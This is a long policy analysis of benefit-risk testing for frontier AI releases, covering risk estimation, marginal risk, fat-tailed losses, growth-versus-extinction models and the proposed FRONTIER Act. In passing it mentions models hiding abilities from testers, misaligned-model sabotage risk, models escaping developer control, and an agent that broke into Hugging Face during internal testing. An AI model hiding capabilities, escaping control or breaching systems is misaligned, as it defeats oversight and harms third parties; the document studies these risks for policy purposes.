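Asking experts for ranges doesn't solve the problem. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their experts' ranges describe uncertainty about the average loss, not how bad a single event could be. The method therefore probably understates the total loss when rare disasters cause most of the damage, and they recommend modelling those disasters separately.

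AI capabilities also change between assessments. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed an average of 16 steps of a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, and finished the attack in none of its ten attempts. Mythos Preview, announced two months later, finished it in six of ten. Tests also become less useful as models improve. In late 2025, Cybench, one of the two benchmarks in the cybercrime study, could still separate stronger models from weaker ones, because the best solved only about 55 to 60 percent of its tasks. By July 2026 the best solved about 93 percent, and Anterola and colleagues rejected the benchmark as too easy.

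For cybercrime, they propose a trigger that doesn't depend on an estimate of harm. A company would have to add safeguards once its model could complete the whole simulated attack within a fixed computing budget. They also require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, to guard against one lucky run. But with the type of interval they chose, a single success puts the lower end above zero however many attempts fail, so the condition adds no protection against luck.

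A faulty test can also distort every scenario at once. If a model hides an ability, or testers fail to bring it out, all the estimates that use the test will be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that this possibility, if included, would outweigh every other source of uncertainty in their risk models. This problem is the AI version of the flawed safety calculation that Ord and colleagues described.

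Some harms are missing from an estimate because nobody has thought of them. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) sort possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those people have imagined and those nobody has imagined. An estimate that sums over known scenarios gives the last group a probability of zero. They call the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience the "Lucretius problem", after the Roman poet.

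Their remedy is for one team to write detailed scenarios and for independent underwriters to estimate the likelihood and cost of each. The two groups repeat the process so that fewer events remain unimagined. Part of this already happens for terrorism. A US government programme asks insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta, and specifies the street corner and the wind speed.

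Such exercises would lengthen the list of scenarios, though nobody could tell how many were still missing. They could also make unlikely events seem more likely, because a detailed story is easy to believe. Carpenter and colleagues expect the underwriters to correct for this by giving implausible stories low probabilities. Many organisations could start with the simpler step of systematically listing the ways people might misuse their systems. Most do not do this, according to Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*.

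### Anthropic's ratings and METR's reviews

Companies' own risk reports often rate risks in words. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, meaning models that act on aims their developers didn't intend, as "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026 Anthropic had raised its rating to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's report. Without numbers, a reader can't tell whether the risk doubled or rose a hundredfold, and can't multiply it by the size of the potential loss to calculate an expected loss.

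According to the same commentary, Anthropic had discovered an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters meant to block dangerous requests, so it lowered its assessment of chemical and biological safety. Earlier ratings were based on more protection than was in place.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has checked some of these ratings, including the one by Bowman and colleagues. In May 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's argument that AI-automated research posed a very low risk of catastrophe, and concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support that claim (METR, 2026).

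A company can argue that a model is safe because it isn't capable of much harm or because its safeguards work. The first argument might justify releasing one model, but it gives little support for releasing the next, more capable one. An assessment based on tested safeguards would stay valid for longer, though someone would still have to check that a stronger model couldn't get around them.

### Marginal risk

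The total risk from AI is so hard to estimate that companies often look at marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools or rival models already create. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to rivals' models in this way, explicitly or implicitly. OpenAI's framework, for instance, let the company relax its safeguards if a rival had released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to judge that relaxing them did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it promised to stay more protective than the rival.

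Judging a model only by the risk it adds to what its rivals have already created makes sense for a single decision. If anyone can already get dangerous help from one model, blocking the same help in another may prevent little harm. But the small increases can add up. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, and a rule lets each new model raise the current level by up to 10 percent. After ten releases, the chance could reach about 2.6 in 1,000. Every release would have met the rule, but no company or government would have decided to accept the final risk.

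The assumption that a second unsafe model adds little risk can also be wrong. Williams and colleagues note that some harms, such as bad health advice, grow with the number of users, and that criminals can combine models with different strengths. A company may also overestimate a rival's model or overlook its safeguards, and then weaken its own safeguards unnecessarily. Williams and colleagues compare weakening safeguards because of a rival's model to an airline asking to reduce its safety measures because a competitor has had more deaths.

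A fixed baseline would show how risk accumulates across releases. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons uses one, comparing the help a model provides with the help available from tools in 2021. But a fixed baseline can lead regulators to blame the latest company for harm that earlier models would have caused anyway. Regulators could ask for a comparison with the fixed baseline to show how far the total risk has risen, and another with what is already available to show what the release changes.

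The choice of baseline also affects the estimate of benefits. If a rival's model already offers the same dangerous help, it probably offers much of the same useful help. A company that measures risk against its rivals' models but benefits against a world without AI is estimating the risk of one decision and the benefits of another.

### What can be measured on the benefit side

Experiments can measure some of a model's benefits once people have access to it. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer support workers and found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by about 15 percent. Less experienced workers gained the most. Users' impressions are less reliable. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20 percent faster, but it had made them 19 percent slower. Today's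 models are far better, but the result is still a reason to measure time saved instead of asking users to estimate it.

Consumers can gain much more from generative AI than they pay for it. Collis and Brynjolfsson asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give it up for a month. The average was about $98, from which they estimated a benefit of $97 billion in 2024 for some 82 million users. This estimate covers only AI's value to its users, so it leaves out fraud victims and people who lose work. It also gives more weight to richer people's preferences, because they tend to demand more money to give something up.

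Company revenue would be a poor measure of a release's benefits. Nordhaus (2004) estimated that American innovators kept only about 2 percent of the value of their inventions, while most of the rest went to consumers. Revenue may also overstate the benefits, since part of it may be a transfer from the company's rivals. A catastrophe would also harm many people who never use AI, just as a rocket failure can harm people who live under its path.

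Forecasts of AI's effect on the whole economy vary about as widely as the risk estimates. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity by about 0.66 percent over ten years. He multiplied the share of work that AI could profitably do, 4.6 percent, by an average cost saving of about 14 percent. In 2023, Goldman Sachs economists forecast a 7 percent increase in world output over a similar period. Acemoglu's inputs came from experiments with much weaker models than today's, so his estimate is probably too low. Neither forecast shows how much a single release would contribute.

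*Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by thezvi, notes that Anthropic's August 2026 report has a section on the benefits of the company operating at the frontier. Whether the world is better off with Anthropic at the frontier is a different question from what users would gain from its next model. If the two questions are not kept separate, a strong case for Anthropic's presence at the frontier could justify almost any release.

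### The gain from releasing now

The benefit of a release depends on what would happen without it. Suppose a new model would be worth $12 billion a year more to users than the best existing one. If nobody would otherwise build anything similar, releasing it gains $120 billion over ten years, before discounting. If the same company would otherwise release it after 90 more days of testing, releasing it now gains only about $3 billion. If a rival would otherwise release an equivalent model in 30 days, the gain is about $1 billion.

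A delay does more harm if it also holds up later models. Every improvement then arrives 90 days late, so the total loss approaches three months of AI's benefits at their later, much higher level. That loss could include lives. About 60 million people die each year, and if AI will eventually prevent 1 percent of those deaths, reaching that point 90 days later would mean about 150,000 more deaths.

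Similarly, a delay reduces the risk of harm only if someone uses the time, for example to fix the model or to repair the software it could attack. If the model is just as dangerous after 90 days, the delay has mostly postponed the risk. A 90-day delay that costs $3 billion is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by more than 0.3 percentage points.

### When the worst case dominates the sum

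Martin Weitzman, an economist who studied climate change, argued that extreme losses can dominate a cost-benefit analysis even when they are very unlikely. His main paper on this was *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). Much depends on how quickly the probabilities fall as the losses grow:

| Loss | Chance, falling 100-fold each row | Expected loss | Chance, falling tenfold each row | Expected loss |
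|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1bn | 1 in 10 | $100m | 1 in 10 | $100m |
| $10bn | 1 in 1,000 | $10m | 1 in 100 | $100m |
| $100bn | 1 in 100,000 | $1m | 1 in 1,000 | $100m |
| $1tn | 1 in 10 million | $0.1m | 1 in 10,000 | $100m |

If the chance falls 100-fold from one row to the next, an analyst can ignore the largest disasters. If it falls only tenfold, each row adds another $100 million, so the total keeps growing as the analyst adds larger disasters.

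Weitzman argued that people with little data about a system cannot rule out extreme outcomes, so the probabilities they assign should fall slowly as outcomes become more extreme, a pattern known as a fat tail. He also assumed that the harm from losing another dollar grows without limit as people approach having nothing. Under these assumptions, society should be willing to give up an unlimited amount to avoid the risk. Weitzman did not recommend doing so. He concluded that the analyst has to cap the worst loss somewhere, and that the answer then depends heavily on the cap.

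One possible way to cap the estimated loss is to use the value of a statistical life. At $13 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth about $4.4 quadrillion. A one-in-a-million chance of losing them all is an expected loss of $4.4 billion, which is more than the 90-day delay would cost, and a one-in-10,000 chance is an expected loss of about $440 billion. No published method can reliably distinguish between those two probabilities for an AI model, but whether a release passes can depend on which one is used.

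Nordhaus (2011) objected that Weitzman's finding of unlimited expected loss requires special assumptions, above all that wellbeing falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. People accept small risks of death every day, and governments spend only modest sums on protection against asteroids, which suggests that they don't treat such losses as unlimited. Pindyck (2011) showed that once the analyst limits how bad a loss can be, a fat tail doesn't necessarily justify more spending than a thin one. He also pointed out that society faces several possible catastrophes and can't spend most of its income on each.

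Weitzman accepted that the loss must have a limit but replied that economists have no agreed way to choose one. His critics were right that the theorem can't tell a government how much to spend, but he was right that not knowing the size of the tail doesn't justify ignoring it. For AI, the benefits may also have a fat tail, since a very capable model might prevent a pandemic or cure major diseases. A calculation that includes extreme losses but only ordinary gains would be biased against release.

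### Avoiding the worst outcome

When nobody can supply probabilities, officials could use the maximin rule, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein, the former head of OIRA, defended a limited use of the rule in *Maximin* (2020). He thinks regulators should normally compare expected costs and benefits, but may focus on the worst case when they can't assign probabilities, the worst case is catastrophic, and preventing it would not cost too much or create a similar danger.

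A 90-day delay meets these conditions fairly well if it costs $3 billion and testers have a specific danger to investigate. A permanent ban meets them poorly because it could mean losing important medical advances and leaving development to a less careful country.

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known objection to maximin in 1975. Someone with a poor job in New York is offered a much better one in Chicago but would have to fly there. Under maximin, the person should stay, because the plane might crash. Sunstein's conditions exclude this case, since crash rates are well known. But the objection still applies where officials have some information, even if rough, because a regulator who considers only the worst case treats a chance of 1 in 100 the same as 1 in a trillion.

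Carpenter and colleagues, who discuss Sunstein's later work on uncertainty, argue that analysts of frontier AI know neither all the possible events nor their probabilities. Maximin can compare only outcomes that someone has imagined, and it can't distinguish between models once critics can describe how each might lead to human extinction. Officials would need to decide how much evidence a worst case requires before it counts, and that decision involves a judgement about probability.

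### Growth against extinction

Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, put the benefits and the worst case into one calculation in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In its simplest version, using AI raises everyone's consumption by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years to use AI before stopping, which ends both the growth and the danger. Jones chose these rates as illustrations, not forecasts.

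With *g* for the growth rate, *δ* for the yearly risk, *c* for today's consumption and *u* for the wellbeing that consumption brings, expected wellbeing after *T* years of AI is:

Expected wellbeing = e^(−δT) × u(c × e^(gT))

Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than *g*/*δ* times yearly consumption, which is 10 times with these rates. Jones estimated that Americans value a year of life at about six times their yearly consumption, so society should start using AI. As people grow richer, this ratio rises because they have more to lose and less need of extra income. Society should stop using AI when the ratio reaches 10.

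How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra income loses its value to people as they get richer. The middle row of the table gives Jones's results, and the other rows apply his formula to different risks.

| Yearly risk of extinction | If each doubling of consumption adds equal wellbeing | If each doubling adds half as much as the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Use AI for 140 years, with a 50% chance of extinction | 11 years, 5% |
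| 1% | 40 years, 33% | 4.5 years, 4% |
| 2% | Do not start | Do not start |

Under the assumption in the last column, money can add only so much to wellbeing, so even infinite consumption would be worth at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction.

Longer lives change the result, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra income does. Suppose 1 percent of people die each year, everyone discounts the future at 1 percent a year, and AI halves the death rate. Each person's discounted life expectancy rises from 50 to about 67 years. People would then accept up to a 25 percent chance of immediate extinction, even with no increase in income.

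The model is simple enough to make the trade-off clear, but it leaves out much of the real choice. In the model, society can't make AI safer by waiting or by paying for research, and the danger ends as soon as people stop using AI. But nobody can recall a real AI system once its weights, the numbers that make it work, are public. The simple version also counts only people alive now. Anyone who values future generations would accept a much smaller risk.

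Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on existential risk, argued for accepting high risks in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He counted only existing people, who will all die eventually without a medical breakthrough. If advanced AI could greatly extend their lives, many of them would die because of a long delay. Under many of the assumptions he tried, the best course was to develop the technology quickly and pause briefly before fully deploying it. His conclusion depends on a very large medical benefit that nobody has demonstrated, and he gave no weight to the generations that extinction would prevent.

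Jones added the missing option of safety work in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). If a life is worth $10 million, a person should be willing to pay $100,000, more than a year's average income in the United States, to remove a 1 percent chance of death. In most of the cases he considered, this reasoning justified spending at least 1 percent of national income each year on reducing the danger, even without counting future generations. The right amount depends on how much risk each dollar removes, and Jones had to assume that figure too.

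## What would a required benefit-risk test do to frontier AI releases?

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, contains a benefit-risk test but would stop few releases directly. The largest AI companies would have to hire licensed assessors to judge whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A company that received a bad report would have to explain what it planned to do, but the bill has no specific penalty for releasing the model anyway. The government could suspend a model only if the danger was imminent, and the model's benefits would be irrelevant to that decision. The test could still lead companies to add safeguards or postpone a release, and doing so would often be better than releasing the model at once or never releasing it.

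### What binds companies now

No American law yet requires a frontier model's benefits to outweigh its risks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents. The state can fine a company for breaking its own framework, but the company sets the framework's thresholds. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 will impose similar duties from January 2027, and Illinois will also require yearly independent audits from 2028. None of these laws requires a company to get state approval before releasing a model.

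European rules come closer to a substantive test. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to release a model only if they judge its remaining risks acceptable. They write the criteria themselves and do not have to show that the model's benefits outweigh its risks. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand that companies restrict or withdraw a model, and to fine companies that refuse.

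An executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models in the United States, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that the accord consists largely of voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety.

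| Rule | Who decides whether the risk is acceptable | Can a bad result stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| State laws | The company | Only if the company's own framework rules out the release |
| EU code of practice | The company, supervised by the Commission | Yes, under the company's criteria or on the Commission's demand |
| Voluntary US review | The company | No |
| Company policies | The company | Yes, but the company can change the policy |

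Company policies sometimes mention benefits, as Anthropic's August 2026 risk report does in its section on the value of operating at the frontier, but the company decides how much weight to give those benefits.

Nevertheless, in June 2026 the government forced Anthropic to take its most advanced models, including Claude Fable 5, off the market for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. It used export controls, which restrict what companies may supply to foreigners but do not test whether a model does more good than harm.

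### What the FRONTIER Act would weigh

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House as H.R. 9925 in July 2026. Under the bill, a company's precautions are acceptable if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", taking into account the probability and size of both. A *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office calls this test the benchmark for the assessors.

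The bill defines risk much more narrowly than benefit. Any anticipated benefit can count, from medical research to entertainment. A risk counts only if it is foreseeable and material, and if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute by giving help with a weapon that is not publicly available, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Most of the extra cybercrime that Anterola and colleagues calculated for Claude Mythos Preview would fall outside this definition, while the benefits to the model's honest users would count in full.

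Large benefits could also outweigh a disaster that nobody would accept. At $13 million a life, an incident that kills 51 people costs $663 million. Under a literal reading of the definition, a model with $20 billion in yearly benefits would pass even if it were certain to cause one such incident every year. An assessor would probably refuse to sign such a report, but would need a reason other than the comparison of costs and benefits.

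The bill sets no value for a life, no discount rate and no baseline. Each organisation that applies for an assessor's licence proposes its own measures and methods, and a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, decides whether those are adequate. The Under Secretary's rules are due within 180 days of enactment. Unless they set common values, two licensed assessors could reach opposite results for the same model.

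### Who assesses a model, and who pays

A developer must hire an assessor only if, over three years, it has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. A company that has spent $20 billion but earned only $1 billion would be exempt. It would still have to publish a risk framework and hire an auditor each year to check that it follows the framework, but nobody would have to judge whether its models' benefits outweigh their risks.

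An assessor must report at least every six months, but not necessarily before each release, so a company could launch several models between two reports. The company has 14 days to say how it will respond to any recommendations. The assessor then has a week to give an opinion on whether that response is adequate. The report and the opinion go to the Under Secretary, and the company publishes a redacted version of the report.

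Fines of up to $1 million a day apply if a company fails to hire an assessor, withholds records or misdescribes its response. The listed violations do not include releasing a model that the assessor considers inadequate. The bill therefore sets a substantive standard, but the duty it imposes is mostly procedural. The Under Secretary might narrow this gap through the licensing rules, which must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action", though that phrase may refer only to assessors. A company could also be fined for a release that broke its own framework. Even then, $1 million a day is a modest deterrent for a model that earns $5 billion a year, or nearly $14 million a day.

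The bill doesn't specify who pays the assessor, but presumably the developer would, since it has to retain one. For the yearly compliance audit, the bill lets the developer pay but forbids linking payment to the result. It leaves the equivalent rules for assessors to the Under Secretary. Banning payment by result would not remove the main problem, which is that a company can choose a more lenient assessor next time. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification.

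Assessors would have some reason to be strict. They could lose their licence if models they had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless they had warned the company and it had ignored them. But the bill protects them from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so a lenient assessor would risk its business and reputation but would be unlikely to pay damages.

### The power to suspend a model

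The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would last 90 days, renewable on a new finding. The company could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence for the order. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

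This power would not require the Secretary to consider a model's benefits, but it might not cover a model that fails the benefit-risk test without posing an immediate danger. Suppose an assessor estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that a model will help someone start a pandemic. The expected loss could far exceed the benefits even if no attack is under way. The bill defines an imminent risk as one that is "present or impending". The Secretary could argue that the risk is present as soon as the model is on sale, the company would reply that no disaster is near, and a judge would have to decide.

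Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification and supports the bill, wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix known weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. One modest option would let the Under Secretary order a company to carry out an assessor's recommendations by a set date.

The bill would also make emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The government could not use export controls to repeat the June 2026 suspension on that ground, though it might still do so if its main concern were which foreigners could use the model.

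### Other proposals and their prospects

Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would give the government a narrower power to stop models. According to CNA, citing Politico, the government could block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge to suspend the model. AI companies could pay their evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. CNA's account doesn't mention any weighing of benefits.

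In his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A fixed wait doesn't require anyone to estimate benefits or the chance of disaster, but it can be too short for some models and pointless for others.

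| Proposal | What could trigger a halt | Who would order it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce | In committee; Trahan is rewriting it |
| Anthropic's draft | Imminent risk from three listed causes | Federal judge | Draft shown to lawmakers |
| Amodei's November proposals | Risky training | Government | Outline, not a bill |
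| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | A reported incident | Department of Homeland Security | In committee |

The House sent the FRONTIER Act to its Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a floor vote was possible in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). By the end of November, Trahan was reworking the bill and might advance it without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

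The July version would stop states from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on AI developers for catastrophic risks. The main known change in Trahan's new version is that it would keep state laws that are more protective, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Trahan published a summary on 19 November but had not released the full text a week later, so the benefit-risk definition could still change.

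Any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January must start again. Democrats will then control both chambers, but President Trump can still veto their bills. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts a push for frontier safety rules but describes their scope and timing as uncertain. In early December, the Associated Press found no clear consensus on which ideas would reach a final bill.

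### A worked release

Suppose a company wants to release a model that would bring $20 billion of benefits in its first year. The assessors are worried about one disaster, a pandemic that would kill 10 million people. At $13 million a life, the loss would be $130 trillion. If *p* is the chance that the release causes this disaster during the year, the benefits outweigh the risk when:

p × $130 trillion < $20 billion

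The release passes if *p* is below about 1 in 6,500.

Suppose the company could instead halve the chance of disaster by waiting 60 days and strengthening its safeguards. The delay would cost 60/365 of the year's benefits, or about $3.3 billion, and would reduce the expected loss by half of *p* × $130 trillion. Waiting would be worth the cost if *p* is above about 1 in 20,000.

| Chance of disaster if released now | Net benefit, release now | Net benefit, release after 60 days | Better choice |
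|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50,000 | $17.4bn | $15.4bn | Release now |
| 1 in 10,000 | $7.0bn | $10.2bn | Wait |
| 1 in 5,000 | −$6.0bn | $3.7bn | Wait |
| 1 in 2,000 | −$45.0bn | −$15.8bn | Do not release |

At 1 in 10,000, immediate release passes the test, although waiting would be worth $3.2 billion more. The Tellico committee had to compare the dam with its alternatives, and the judges in the asbestos case faulted EPA for skipping that step. The FRONTIER Act's definition mentions no alternatives, so an assessor could approve the release without considering a delay. Requiring that comparison would probably affect more releases than the basic test, because it would also apply to models whose benefits outweigh their risks.

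If 60 days of work would cut the chance of disaster by only a tenth instead of half, the delay is worthwhile only if that chance is above about 1 in 4,000. A company or regulator that proposes a delay should therefore name the test or repair the delay is for.

A benefit-risk test is also far more permissive than the limits on other hazardous activities. With a 1 in 6,500 chance of causing the disaster, the model would pass despite about 1,500 expected deaths. The US limit for space launches is 0.0001 expected casualties, which for this disaster would require a chance below 1 in 100 billion. Nobody could show that an AI model's risk was that low, so the limit would amount to a ban on any model that might plausibly cause such a pandemic.

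### When rivals offer the same benefit

If a rival already sells a model that would give the same users $19 billion of the $20 billion in benefits, the new release adds only $1 billion. If it still adds all of the danger, it passes the test only when the chance of disaster is below 1 in 130,000, and a 60-day delay is worthwhile when that chance is above about 1 in 400,000.

The rival's model may create much of the same danger too. Suppose nine-tenths of the risk would exist without the new release, because attackers could use the rival's model instead. The result then depends on which side of the calculation the company adjusts:

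| What the company adjusts for the rival's model | Highest chance of disaster that passes |
|---|---|
| Neither benefits nor risks | 1 in 6,500 |
| Benefits only | 1 in 130,000 |
| Both benefits and risks | 1 in 13,000 |
| Risks only | 1 in 650 |

A company that adjusted only the risks could pass the test with a chance of disaster 20 times as high as a company that adjusted both risks and benefits. The FRONTIER Act partly prevents this, because it excludes dangerous information only if people can already find it somewhere other than an AI model of this general kind. A company couldn't exclude its model's answers because a rival's chatbot already gives them. The bill has no matching rule for benefits, so the company could apparently count the full $20 billion in benefits.

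Making neither adjustment treats all companies alike, but it credits each with benefits users would have had anyway. Making both adjustments gives the better estimate of what one release changes, though the Under Secretary would also need to track the total risk.

### Fixed values and independent authors

The Under Secretary should set the value of a life, the discount rate and the baseline before any company submits a model. The rules should also cover deaths abroad. If the 10 million deaths were spread evenly over the world's population, about 415,000 would be American. If the test counted only those deaths, and Americans received all the benefits, the release would pass at any chance of catastrophe below about 1 in 270. The bill's definition of a catastrophe doesn't distinguish between Americans and foreigners, but the current administration has told agencies to count only domestic damage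 from carbon emissions wherever the law allows.

An administration could still change these values for everyone, so assessors should publish each result with the main alternatives beside it.

The company has the best information about its own model and has to supply much of the evidence, but it should not also choose its assessors. Congress could follow Norway's example of outside review by having the Under Secretary assign assessors and pay them from a levy on developers. The FRONTIER Act already lets the Under Secretary charge developers fees to fund a public register.

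A government laboratory could do part of the work. The sponsors' broader June draft would have given CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, legal standing and a director to oversee evaluations, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Government testers wouldn't rely on contracts from the companies they test, but they would need enough staff and computing power to keep up, and political appointees could pressure them.

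Assessors would also need economists. A specialist in viruses or computer security can judge whether a safeguard works but may be unable to check a claim of $20 billion in benefits. An AI company would have as much reason to give optimistic estimates as the sponsors of railways and the Shuttle had.

### The burden of proof

Uncertainty would favour release under the present text, because nobody has to prove that a model passes the test before it is released, and the Secretary must show that the risk is imminent to suspend it afterwards. If experts cannot agree whether the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, the model stays on the market.

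Congress could require a company to show that its safeguards work before it releases a model that can complete an agreed test of dangerous ability, such as a simulated attack on a computer network. Other models could go ahead without a full analysis, as routine projects do under American environmental law.

Requiring complete proof of safety would go too far, because nobody can prove that a rare disaster won't happen. A reasonable rule would require the company to answer specific doubts within a fixed period. If the company's evidence didn't resolve them, the regulator could allow a restricted release, for example to customers whose identity the company had checked. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders already allow restrictions by user, purpose or safeguard.

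### Internal use and open weights

A review before public release can come too late if the company is already using the model. In July 2026, an agent built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The breach began in an internal test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, according to Broadband Breakfast. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill might not have applied to this breach, because it covers only systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing.

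The FRONTIER Act covers internal use as well as release, and would require developers to send the government a summary of the internal risks about every three months. But a company could give a new model wide access to the company's computers months before the assessor's next report. It would be better to do the first review before the model gets that access or starts to help build its successor. The public would lose little from a short delay at that stage, unless it also delayed later models.

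Publishing a model's weights calls for a stricter test, because the company cannot recall them. Suppose a model has a 90 percent chance of being harmless and a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, in which case it has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing the $130 trillion disaster. The average risk is 1 in 10,000 a year. Suppose also that everyone learns after one year whether the model is dangerous, and that it would bring $20 billion of benefits a year for five years.

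If the company keeps the weights private, the first year has an expected net benefit of $7 billion. The company then withdraws the model if it is dangerous. If it is harmless, users receive another $80 billion in benefits, which adds $72 billion to the expected net benefit, for a total of $79 billion. If the company publishes the weights, any danger continues for all five years. The expected benefits are $100 billion and the expected loss is $65 billion, for an expected net benefit of $35 billion.

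Both releases pass the test, but the ability to withdraw the model is worth $44 billion. Open weights have advantages, such as letting researchers study and adapt the model, but these would have to be worth at least $44 billion to make up for losing that ability. The FRONTIER Act counts the release of weights as a substantial modification, so the developer would have to publish a new report, but the Act does not require stronger evidence of safety. An emergency order could bind the developer and people working with it, but not everyone else who had already downloaded a copy.

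### Later checks

Checking forecasts after release would be easier for AI than for railways, because a company could compare them with actual use within months. Before release, it could record how many people it expects to use the model, how much time they will save and how often its safeguards will fail. An assessor could publish the results a year later. The FRONTIER Act requires incident reports within 72 hours and a yearly public-sector review of the market for assessors and their independence, but it doesn't require anyone to check whether the expected benefits arrived.

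Such checks can't directly test an estimate that the chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000, but they can test some of the assumptions behind it, such as how many users try to misuse the model and how many succeed. If safeguards fail five times as often as the company predicted, the assessor should raise the disaster estimate for the next model too.

### Objections

The assessors' fees would be small, although cost is companies' most obvious objection. If two assessments a year cost $50 million together, they would equal 0.25 percent of the $20 billion in the example. The 60-day delay costs more than 60 times as much as the fees.

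Delay is therefore the more serious concern, particularly if foreign developers or American rivals do not have to wait. Users might switch to a rival's model that is no safer, which would make waiting less beneficial and the company less willing to do it. Applying the same rule and a firm review deadline to every company with similarly dangerous models would help, though American law cannot bind a developer that does all its business abroad. The review period should pause while a company owes documents. Otherwise, a company that expects automatic approval at the deadline has a reason to supply them late.

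A slow start may be a bigger problem than slow reviews. The Under Secretary has 180 days after enactment to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers then have up to a year from the first suitable licence to hire an assessor. The first report could arrive two years after the bill becomes law. According to a statement on Capitol Releases, one supporter wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready.

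Smaller companies fear that safety rules protect established ones. A supporter quoted by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office argues that the bill avoids this by applying its duties only to companies that spend heavily on research. The thresholds spare small companies, but a careful comparison with rivals could still favour whoever releases first. In the earlier example, the first company gets credit for $19 billion of benefits and the second for only $1 billion. Regulators should count lower prices and wider choice as benefits of the second release, but should not excuse it from the safety test.

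Some critics consider any weighing of benefits too permissive. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted by the Associated Press, compared AI companies' pursuit of it to Russian roulette. As with rocket launches, the danger would fall partly on people who had not agreed to it. This is a good reason to cap the chance of the worst disasters in addition to requiring a benefit-risk test, even though officials would have to enforce the cap with rough estimates.

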